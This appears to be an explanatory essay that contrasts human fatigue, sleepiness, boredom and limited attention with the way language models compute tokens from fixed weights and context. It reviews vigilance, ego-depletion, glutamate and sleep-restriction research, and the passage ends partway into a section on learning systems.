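# Cognition without fatigue, sleep, boredom or limited attention

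## What do fatigue, sleep, boredom and limited attention mean for a person and for a language model?

Fatigue, the need for sleep, boredom and limited attention affect how long people can work and how many mistakes they make, and employers, schools and regulators arrange working hours around them. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It has no body or working day, and people often call such programs tireless. Users who see the same programs do worse late in a long job sometimes call them tired. Both words got their meaning from human life, so it helps to explain what they mean for people first.

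Broadly defined, fatigue is a state that results from exertion or long wakefulness, lowers a person's performance or willingness to continue, and eases with rest.

The glossary of the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* (2016) describes sleep as a reversible state in which conscious control of the brain is absent and the brain processes very little of what the senses deliver. According to the glossary, the brain uses this time to sort and store the day's experiences and restore systems that waking activity has run down. The need for sleep limits a person's thinking. Pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake, even if they do nothing all day, and eases during sleep. A body clock tied to day and night also makes sleep easier at some hours than at others.

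Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to occupy the mind and not finding it in the task at hand. A well-rested person can be bored, and rest does not help, but a more interesting task does.

In psychology, attention means selecting some things for processing at the expense of others. People can select only a few things at a time, and they can focus on one goal for only so long before something else distracts them. Rest helps them stay focused, but it does not remove the limit on how much they can take in at once. Even a well-rested person cannot properly follow two conversations at the same time.

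### Four things that go by the name of fatigue

*Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* acknowledges that fatigue has no standard classification. The word covers at least four things that can occur separately.

One sign of mental fatigue is that performance declines with time on task. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual ways to study fatigue. In a time-on-task protocol, people do one long, effortful task, and the experimenter looks for a decline in performance. In a sequential protocol, people do either an effortful or an easy task, then a second effortful task, and those who started with the effortful one generally do worse on the second. *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* gives a simple example of a time-on-task measurement, which compares the first and second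 halves of a 30-minute Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People also get better at a task with practice, so the measured curve combines both effects. The best-known declines with time on task come from vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare signals over long periods.

Unlike fatigue from hard work, sleepiness can come from short sleep, long wakefulness or being awake at the wrong hour of the night, without any work. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, tried to separate the effects of sleepiness from those of hard work. Their participants, mostly firefighters, police officers and soldiers, did a memory task, a task that required withholding responses and a simulation of cockpit duties. Forty people did easy and hard versions.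 In the hard cockpit simulation, their tracking error rose by about a fifth and their error in managing fuel levels by more than a third, and across the tasks they reported more workload and fatigue. Another group of 27 did the tasks before bedtime and again after only about two hours of sleep. They mainly reported more drowsiness and mind wandering, while their performance changed less and only on some tasks.

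The separation is real but less clean than it looks. The researchers built their fatigue score from six ratings of the task's demands and three ratings of sleepiness, so a harder task raises the score almost by definition. They also tested the second group right after waking them, when anyone is groggy, however much they have slept.

Fatigue also includes the feeling of effort, the sense that the same work has become harder to do. *Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis* draws on a classification by Kluger and colleagues that puts this feeling, together with weariness and exhaustion, under "perceptions of fatigue", and puts measured change in performance under "performance fatigability". Experiments support this distinction. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, 32 minutes of a demanding mental task made people feel more fatigued, and the feeling was still above its starting level 20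 minutes after they finished, yet their speed and accuracy during the task held steady. Earlier studies had found that accuracy fell. *Mental fatigue does not affect static balance* also found that people felt more fatigued while their performance on Stroop tasks held steady, and cites similar results from 90-minute sessions. It suggests that people may put enough extra effort into a demanding task to keep their performance up, but feel more fatigued as a result, while measured decline is more common on monotonous and unchallenging work. If so, we can't infer much about how a person feels from steady performance.

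The remaining sense of fatigue is unwillingness to continue. *Highlighting the Role of Mental Fatigue as a Health Risk Factor* reports that mentally tired people become less ready to take on effortful activity, and that a given physical task feels harder to them although their heart and metabolism respond to it as before. Feelings of effort and unwillingness usually occur together, but a climber can feel enormous strain and carry on, and an office worker can feel almost none and stop for lunch. The promise of payment can also change both. In the experiment that *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* describes, ratings of fatigue and effort rose as the work went on and fell when the experimenters added a reward, while engagement with the task fell and then rose.

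One influential theory, by Kurzban and colleagues, explicitly links effort to unwillingness. It holds that the feeling of effort signals opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by doing a task. *Feeling the force* explains that the theory treats this "motivational fatigue" as separate from the fatigue that follows sleep loss. The paper adds that a hard task makes a person give up daydreaming, among other things, which is always available and instantly rewarding. But *When do we experience effort?* claims to have two decisive objections to accounts that explain effort as a signal of cost.

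Aviation has a practical definition of fatigue, which ICAO describes as "a physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability" that can impair a person's alertness and ability to carry out safety-related duties. The definition lists the causes as sleep loss, extended wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, and mental or physical workload. It has legal weight because it appears in Annex 6 to the international civil aviation convention, which covers the operation of aircraft. The fatigue provisions in ICAO's *Operation of Aircraft* (2011) have applied since December 2011. According to ICAO's *cabin crew fatigue management* page, they require states to regulate fatigue on scientific principles by setting limits on flight time, duty and rest. States may also allow airlines to run their own monitored systems.

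ICAO's definition of fatigue treats decline through work and sleepiness as one thing, since the result in the cockpit is the same. It leaves out how the person feels and whether they want to go on. That is sensible for a safety regulator because, as the ICAO manual notes, people who build up a sleep debt over several nights tend to become less reliable judges of their own impairment, so a pilot's feeling fine is weak evidence that they are unimpaired. The definition would be poorly suited to studying why someone gives up on a dull task.

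### How a language model runs

A developer trains a language model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text well. In ordinary use afterwards, the program uses the weights in every calculation but does not change them.

The model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Its context is all the text it can use at a given moment, which may include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents and the model's own output so far. The program uses the context and the weights to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the calculation again for the next one. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens,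 and at zero the program always picks the most probable one.

The context therefore grows as the work proceeds, up to a maximum size called the context window. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, and nothing that happens in one affects another unless somebody copies text from one to the other.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools until a task ends. The model cannot open a file or search the web by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does this. To fix a bug, for example, the model might output a request to open a file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and might output a request to run a test, and the harness adds the result of that too. A day's work for an agent is a long series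 of separate calls to the model, most of them with a longer context than the one before.

The harness also controls what stays in the context. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* explains that tool results often fill an agent's context window, and describes two features that help developers manage this. One automatically removes old tool results as the window nears its limit. The other lets the model save notes to files on the developer's own storage, which later sessions can open. These notes carry information between sessions as text added to a new context, without changing the model's weights.

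### Two meanings of "attention"

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, and its central operation has the name "attention", which invites confusion with the human faculty. In a transformer, attention is a weighting of tokens. For the token it is working on, the program calculates a relevance score for each token in the context up to that point, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

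weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program blends information from the tokens in those proportions. It does this many times in parallel and through many layers, and calculates new weights for every token it produces.

A transformer's attention mechanism resembles human attention in that some inputs count for more than others. But a person has to sustain attention over time, and it flags, drifts to other subjects and depends on how alert the person is. A transformer computes a weighted sum in a fraction of a second and then repeats the process, and nothing in the arithmetic makes the thousandth round less precise than the first. Having "attention" in this sense therefore does not show whether a model has a limited attention span. Experiments on long contexts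 are needed to find out whether they strain the mechanism in some other way.

### The first call and the millionth

Everything that goes into a model's next token fits on one line:

probabilities of the next token = f(weights, context, settings)

The formula has no term for how many calls came before, how long the machine has been running or what the model computed an hour ago. With fixed weights and settings, the same context gives the same output probabilities on the first call and the millionth. The outputs can still differ because the software draws at random from those probabilities. Millions of calls may run at the same time, so the millionth need not come long after the first.

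An experimenter cannot return a person to exactly the same state and ask the same question again, because by then the person is older, has been awake longer and remembers the first time.

The formula is slightly idealised. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the AI company sent a large open model the same prompt, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers should have been identical, but the company got 80 different ones. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

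The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting tiny differences can occasionally change which of two tokens the model chooses. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test its best version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which concerns another widely used serving program, gives the same cause, but it builds on the earlier work and so is not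 a fully independent check.

This variation could loosely resemble a daily rhythm, since servers are busier at some hours than at others. But it depends on what other requests the server is handling at that moment, not on the model's own past work. The test measured how often answers differed and did not grade them, so it gives no evidence that a busy server makes answers worse.

A model can also seem different from one week to the next because a company has replaced the weights behind the product's name or changed the instructions it places at the start of every context. A system that kept learning while in use would be an exception to the rule, because its weights would change.

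In the ordinary case, if a model's work gets worse over a long session, the cause must be in the context, the settings or the serving system. A new instance given the full context from the sixth hour of a session that is going badly would compute the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding differences. If the old instance were given a short, clean context, it would be indistinguishable from a new one.

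## Why does human performance fall with time on task?

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to work out how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be. Operators only had to watch a screen for an occasional echo, but they missed more echoes as the shift went on. His experiments, published in 1948, began the laboratory study of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals during a long watch.

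*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes Mackworth's apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one equal step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the observer had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Those who watched without a break missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their detection stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who had the break recovered completely.

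Mackworth also tried giving people a reason to stay alert. One group did the two-hour watch while waiting for a phone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. Another group also watched a display of an aircraft supposedly due to enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to expect more skips at that point. The warning made no difference, so the call may have helped mainly by breaking up the monotony. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, group the call with the half-hour break and add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

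### Missing a signal and declining to report it

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that detections can fall for at least two reasons. Observers may become worse at telling skips from ordinary steps, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal when there was none.

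The theory assumes that each movement of the pointer makes an impression of a certain strength on the observer. Skips make stronger impressions than ordinary steps on average, but both vary, so a weak skip can look like a strong ordinary step. If we plot the two sets of impressions, we get two overlapping bell curves. The observer reports a skip whenever an impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the centres, so a higher c means a more reluctant observer. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

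d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and an hour later the hit rate is 60%. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
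|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, mostly more reluctant to report | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Later, only worse at telling skips from steps | 60% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Later, unchanged but not watching a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

When false alarms fall to 4%, d′ barely changes while c more than triples. The watcher can still tell skips from steps almost as well as before, but is more reluctant to report skips. If the watcher had become worse at telling them apart and kept the same criterion, false alarms would have risen to 24%. The last row is harder to interpret, because someone who looks away for a quarter of the time appears both less sensitive and more reluctant, although neither is true while they are watching.

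Observers can become more reluctant to report signals without being tired. When one movement in a hundred is a signal, an observer with a d′ of 2.12 who wanted to make as few errors as possible, and considered a miss no worse than a false alarm, would set c at about 2.17 and catch only about 13% of the skips. Almost everybody starts out far more willing to report. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate describe, supports the idea that people begin by overestimating how often signals occur and then cut back their reports until they roughly match the true rate. If so, part of the decline is learning. Reporting less is still a bad outcome on a radar watch, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

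Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about whether sensitivity falls as well. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to a shift in the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose observers watched for a brief pause in a steadily moving clock hand, found that d′ fell. To reconcile such results, Parasuraman later proposed a rule based on his finding that d′ fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, people listened for a slightly louder tone, or for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only for the louder tone at the fast rate. In 1995 See and colleagues weakened the rule when they analysed 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including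 many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no fall.

Some of these apparent losses come from the way researchers measure sensitivity. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. Suppose a watcher's hits fall from 80% to 60%, with no false alarms at either point. The sensitivity measure, d′, can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers replace the zero with a small number such as 0.5%. Measured d′ then falls from 3.42 to 2.83, even if the watcher only became more reluctant to report a signal, because the false-alarm rate couldn't fall along with the hit rate.

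Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, while for another, some named creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers pooled all the responses. When they compared the targets only with the similar creatures, they found a shift in criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Other researchers objected that this work ignored much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it doesn't justify dismissing sensitivity loss. But when another team reanalysed a large data set with a method that allows for lapses, in which a person doesn't respond at all, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

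The shift in criterion is therefore the best-established part of the vigilance decrement. Lapses contribute in at least some tasks, and the evidence for a real loss of sensitivity is strongest in tasks where events come quickly and people must hold information in memory.

### Rival explanations

Signal detection theory describes the decline but does not explain it. There are a few kinds of explanation, and their predictions differ most when the stakes are raised or the task changes.

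Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard, stressful work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. This fits the finding that sensitivity often falls more when events come faster. In See and colleagues' analysis, the predicted loss on tasks where people compare sights or sounds with a standard in memory rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to a large effect at the fastest.

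The underload or "mindlessness" account instead starts from the observation that watching is dull. With so little to do, people stop engaging with the task and respond out of habit, or their minds drift elsewhere. Boredom is related, though a person can respond mindlessly without feeling bored. This account easily explains why a phone call helps, but it is harder to explain with it why people do worse when the task speeds up.

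Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined parts of both in 2015. On their account, the total supply of attention stays constant, but the mind wanders by default, and a person needs control to keep attention on the task. As this control weakens with time, more attention goes to unrelated thoughts, and performance drops once too little remains for the task. Demanding tasks should suffer first because they need more attention.

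Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), whose theory of effort came up earlier, argue in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that people put less into a task because they feel its opportunity cost, not because some supply runs down. Effort has this cost because some mental processes, especially those used for planning and self-control, can serve only a few tasks at once. *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* explains why the decline should get worse with time: as people gain experience of a task, they expect less benefit from giving it their full effort. *Feeling the force* notes that if the reward is fixed, the balance of cost and reward keeps getting worse.

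According to the metabolic account, hard thinking changes the chemistry of the brain regions that do it, for example by building up a substance that is harmful in excess. Those regions are then harder to use until the brain has cleared the substance away.

The accounts make different predictions, though their supporters have often adjusted them to fit new results.

| Account | What should make the decline steeper | A bigger reward late in the task | A switch to a different, equally demanding task |
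|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Harder or faster work | Little help once the supply is low | Helps only if the new task draws on another supply |
| Underload | Monotony | Helps if it makes the task more engaging | Helps |
| Failing control of attention | Long pursuit of a single goal | Helps by giving the person a reason to refocus | Probably helps |
| Opportunity cost | Attractive alternatives, poor pay | Helps at once | Helps if the new task is worth more to the person |
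| Metabolic build-up | Hours of demanding control | Helps, but the underlying cost remains | Little help if the new task needs the same brain regions |

### Ego depletion

The best-known test of a depletion theory began in 1998, when Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term ego depletion. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the usual experiment in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. It follows the sequential protocol from the previous section, with a first task meant to deplete one group's self-control.

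For over a decade the published record supported the prediction. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes an influential meta-analysis that combined 198 tests from 83 studies. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the average effect as d = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67). Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection. An effect of 0.62 would mean that a random person from the depleted group did worse than one from the other group about two-thirds of the time.

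But journals are more likely to publish positive results, particularly from small studies. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, the original meta-analysis reported no test for this bias. When Carter and McCullough corrected for it in the same data, the effect disappeared and even reversed. A later meta-analysis that used stricter rules and included unpublished studies found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test.

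Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions, so new experiments were the better test. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, used one of the most common depleting tasks and found no effect. In the same year Hagger and Chatzisarantis, two of the researchers behind the 0.62 estimate, led a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. At that size a depleted person would do worse than an undepleted one about 51 times in 100. In their commentary, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016), Hagger and Chatzisarantis set their earlier figure beside the corrected estimate, which was close to zero.

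Defenders of the effect blamed the task. The original version asked people to cross out every letter e until it became a habit, and then, on a text that was hard to read, to follow complicated rules that broke the habit. Dang (2016) objects in a commentary, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, that the 23 laboratories kept only the complicated rules. If people never had to override a habit, the task may not have drawn on much self-control. The objection is reasonable, but Vohs and colleagues (2021) then tested the effect in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 people, using procedures they had developed with experts on the effect, and found d = 0.06. Englert and Bertrams dispute that this test settles the matter either way.

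Any effect of a few minutes of self-control on the next task is probably too small to matter in ordinary life. But these experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of six hours of hard work.

### Six hours of hard work and glutamate

*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) reports a much longer experiment, in which 40 people did mental tasks for 6.25 hours. Letters appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, people said whether a letter matched an earlier one, and in the other they classified letters by a rule that depended on the letter's colour. Hard versions were given to 24 people, who had to remember the letter from three steps back or switch rules 12 times in 24 letters. The other 16 did easy versions, with one step back or a single switch.

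The usual measures of fatigue were similar in both groups. Accuracy fell slightly, at a similar rate, and stayed above 80%. Both groups also reported feeling more tired over time, by about the same amount.

The difference appeared in the choices participants made after each block of 24 letters. They chose between a smaller reward with little or no drawback and €50 with a larger one, such as a longer wait, a harder half-hour of mental work after the experiment, a harder session on an exercise bike, or a lower chance of getting the money. The researchers had adjusted the options so that everybody began the day choosing the smaller reward about half the time. As the day went on, the hard group increasingly accepted less money to avoid waiting and effort. The easy group did not, and neither group changed its attitude to risk. The hard group's pupils also widened less during the decisions, which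 suggests that the group was putting less effort into them. Both groups had spent equally long at the screen, so time alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers also measured glutamate using magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of chemicals in a region of the brain. Glutamate is the brain's main excitatory messenger, and it can damage cells if too much collects outside them. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which people use to control their own thinking. The groups did not differ in this way in the visual cortex, although participants had been looking at letters all day. Wiehler and colleagues propose that the brain uses the prefrontal region less to keep glutamate within safe limits, and that people experience this as control taking more effort.

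The chemical part of this explanation is much weaker than the behavioural part. Glutamate concentration differed between the groups because it fell in the easy group, whereas the researchers had expected it to rise in the hard group. Across participants, the rise in low-cost choices did not correlate significantly with the rise in concentration (r = 0.30), but it did correlate with a measure of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved (r = 0.43, p = 0.039). The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

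In *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, Möller (2022) argues that the extra glutamate is unlikely to have built up outside cells. The groups' glutamate levels differed by about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per litre of tissue. The space outside cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if the extra glutamate had collected there, its concentration would have reached about 5 millimoles per litre. A few minutes at a hundredth of that level can kill cells. Even if every synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, released its glutamate at once, the scanner's reading would rise by only about 0.15%, far too little to detect. Möller also notes that the researchers took no scans before the work began, and suggests that the easy task may have become automatic and needed less energy. He doesn't reject a metabolic explanation, and thinks that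 hard work might use up some other substance.

### The parole judges

Many people know the idea of decision fatigue from a study of Israeli parole boards that Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published in 2011. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by its end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they make the easier choice, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

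This would mean that a prisoner's freedom depended largely on his place in the queue. But the comparison works only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits, and Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon reported that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison they usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners won parole much less often than prisoners with one. Cases at the end of a session were therefore weaker than those at the start of the next, whether or not the judges were tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

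Glöckner showed in 2016 that the timing of breaks could also create part of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would hear mostly quick refusals at the end. Tiredness may still have some effect, but nobody can tell its size from the original graph. The original study also can't separate the effects of rest and food, since the judges got both at once.

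### What a reward or a change of task restores

Controlled experiments give better evidence on recovery. Wiehler and colleagues note that raising the payoff tends to improve performance even in exhausted people. In their own experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and stayed accurate all day. Short interruptions also help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like device while also responding to flashes of light. Among those who got a 30-second interruption every five minutes, detections fell much less and responses slowed much less.

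If people had used up something they needed for the task, a promise of money could not bring it back. A theory that compares the mind to an emptying fuel tank therefore fails unless people hold some fuel in reserve. That isn't absurd, since runners sprint at the end of a race. But if performance depends on how much of the reserve someone is willing to use, the theory predicts nearly the same behaviour as one about costs, and researchers would have to measure the fuel to distinguish them. Blood glucose was the leading candidate for the fuel, but the evidence for it has not held up.

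The benefit of short interruptions is also hard to explain as refuelling. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* cites evidence that the brain takes several minutes to return to its earlier pattern of activity after a memory task, and longer after a harder version. Thirty seconds is probably too short for that recovery, but long enough to break the monotony and refresh the person's memory of the goal. This favours the underload account, the account of failing control and the opportunity-cost theory, but doesn't clearly distinguish between them.

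The opportunity-cost theory best explains the effects of rewards, since on this theory people reduce their effort when the task is no longer worth it. Wiehler and colleagues object that the brain could switch to a better activity without producing an unpleasant feeling. They also object that fatigue in people with burnout or depression stops them from enjoying the alternatives, which is the opposite of what a signal to do something better should achieve. Kurzban and colleagues have a partial answer to the first objection, because on their view the feeling is how the comparison between the task and its alternatives influences behaviour. The second is harder to answer, although a system that works well in healthy people can malfunction in illness.

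The theory also has trouble explaining after-effects. A task's opportunity cost ends when the task does, so a hard day should not make someone less willing to do an unrelated session on an exercise bike. But it did, even though the participants regularly switched between the two letter tasks and the choices. A supporter could say that people who have worked hard all day value leisure more. Without an independent measure of that value, this explanation is as hard to test as the hidden reserve.

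Stimulants also restore performance, and not only in people. Klein and Feltmate report that rats and jumping spiders get worse during long watches too. Nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine reversed the decline in rats, and caffeine reduced it in spiders. The reward for the task stayed the same in both cases, so at least part of the decline must depend on the state of the nervous system. Sleep loss also speeds up the decline in people.

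The theories that best fit the evidence treat the decline as a change in how much control a person is willing to exert on a task, which can fall for physical reasons. The glutamate account is one version, but the general idea could be right even if glutamate plays no part. Underload remains a plausible explanation for decline during monotonous watches, but explains little about a day of hard memory tasks. Some real loss of capacity may also occur. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes that the brain's units for effortful work gradually weaken with use, in addition to the drop in willingness that the other theories describe. Testing this would require offering people a reward large enough to make them try their hardest at the end of a long day, then measuring how far they still fell short of their morning performance.

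## What does sleep do, and would a machine that learns need something like it?

A night's sleep undoes most of the effects of a long day of hard work. Sleep also helps with consolidation, the process of turning recent experience into lasting memory or skill, and it seems to help maintain the brain. These functions are easy to confuse because they happen during the same hours, but a machine might need one and not the others.

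### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Alexander Borbély proposed the two-process model in 1982 to explain when people sleep. He called the pressure to sleep Process S and the body clock Process C. *Development of the circadian system in early life* describes the clock as pushing toward sleep from the evening until the middle of the night, and toward wakefulness from the early morning. During the day the clock offsets the rising pressure, so a rested person can stay alert into the evening. The model also explains why someone who stays up all night often feels better at ten in the morning than they did at four, despite having been awake six hours longer.

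Sleep pressure changes quickly at first and then more slowly, both on the way up and on the way down. On a scale from 0 to 1:

after t hours awake: S = 1 − (1 − S on waking) × exp(−t ÷ 18)

after t hours asleep: S = S at bedtime × exp(−t ÷ 4)

The constants 18 and 4 are round numbers close to the values researchers usually fit to human sleep. With them, a person who sleeps eight hours every night goes to bed with a pressure of about 0.62 and wakes with about 0.08.

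Nobody can measure sleep pressure directly, so researchers estimate it from slow-wave activity, the strength of the large, slow waves in the brain's electrical activity during deep sleep. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, describes the experiments behind this choice. Slow-wave activity is high at the start of sleep, falls exponentially as sleep continues, and is higher than usual after a night without sleep. The table lists the formulas alongside measurements from *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*.

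| Schedule | Pressure at bedtime, from the formulas | Slow-wave activity in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of sleep for two to four nights | About 22% above normal | 15–20% above normal |
| Six hours of sleep for seven nights | About 10% above normal | 6% above normal |
| About 40 hours awake | About 44% above normal | About 40% above normal |

The formulas overshoot slightly but reproduce the pattern. When sleep is cut short every night, slow-wave activity levels off after a few days. Sleep pressure builds more slowly as it nears its upper limit, and the first hours of sleep remove most of it.

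### Two weeks of short nights

*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes an experiment in which the alertness of people on four-hour nights did not level off after a small decline over the first few days, as it would if alertness depended only on sleep pressure.

The experiment and a companion study involved 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. After three ordinary nights in the laboratory, 13 people spent four hours a night in bed for 14 nights, 13 spent six hours and 9 spent eight. In the companion study, another group did not sleep for three nights. Every two hours while awake, participants took a set of tests, including a ten-minute reaction test in which they responded to a signal as soon as it appeared. The researchers counted lapses, which were responses that took more than half a second.

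Lapses increased day after day in the four-hour and six-hour groups, and the four-hour group did worst. By the end, restricting sleep to six hours or less had impaired people as much as up to two nights without sleep. Even the eight-hour group got slightly worse, perhaps because they slept for only 84% of their time in bed, about 6.7 hours.

The participants mostly did not notice. Their sleepiness ratings rose after the first short nights, then changed little, and did not clearly differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups. This fits the warning about sleep debt in ICAO's manual and helps explain why so many people believe they manage well on six hours.

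*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, 2003) reports a separate experiment in which 66 people spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. Lapses in the three-hour group rose steadily throughout. Recovery can also be slow. *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction* (Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in which people spent four hours a night in bed for five nights, then had one recovery night of up to ten hours in bed. Some impairments remained even after ten hours.

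Some researchers had expected people to cope with less sleep. Horne argued that only a "core" of the night's sleep is necessary and the rest is optional. He first put this core at four to five hours, but raised it to six after experiments of this kind. The six-hour group still got worse, though Horne could reply that its members slept only about five and a half of their six hours in bed.

Van Dongen and colleagues also had to explain why three nights without sleep did more harm than the amount of sleep lost would suggest. They proposed counting hours awake beyond what a person can sustain, which they estimated at 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps 3.9 hours a night is awake for about 20.1 hours, so each day adds about 4.3 hours of excess wakefulness. Each further day without sleep adds 24 hours, as much as five or six of those short nights. Lapses rose almost in a straight line with this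 total, whether it came from short nights or from no sleep.

In an editorial, Czeisler objected that the calculation treats four hours of sleep as enough to reset the limit to almost 16 hours, and asked whether much shorter sleep would do the same. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) replied with data from nine people who spent two hours a night in bed and did worse than the formula predicted. The formula fitted again when they cut the limit to 4.59 hours, in proportion to how little deep sleep these people got. But they made this adjustment after seeing the results, so it can't confirm the theory, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove deep sleep is what matters.

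The two-process model therefore predicts sleep depth much better than it predicts performance the next day. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* also found little evidence that sleep pressure accumulates over repeated short nights. Something other than sleep pressure accumulates, and Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that researchers had not yet identified it.

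### Why the brain learns at two speeds

People need to learn some things at once, such as where they parked this morning, and others over years, such as what cars are generally like. The theory of complementary learning systems holds that different parts of the brain handle these two kinds of learning. According to *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores experiences quickly and gives each its own pattern of activity, even when the experiences are alike. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns gradually and uses overlapping patterns for similar things, which allows it to generalise.

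A simple example shows why a single fast system wouldn't work. Suppose a network scores whether a bird can fly, where 1 means it can and 0 means it can't, by adding a number for each feature the bird has. "Has feathers" and "has a light body" both start at 0.5, so a robin, which has both, correctly scores 1. The network then learns about a penguin, which has feathers but not a light body. To lower the penguin's score from 0.5 to 0, it reduces the number for feathers to 0. The robin's score falls to 0.5, although the network has learned nothing new about robins.

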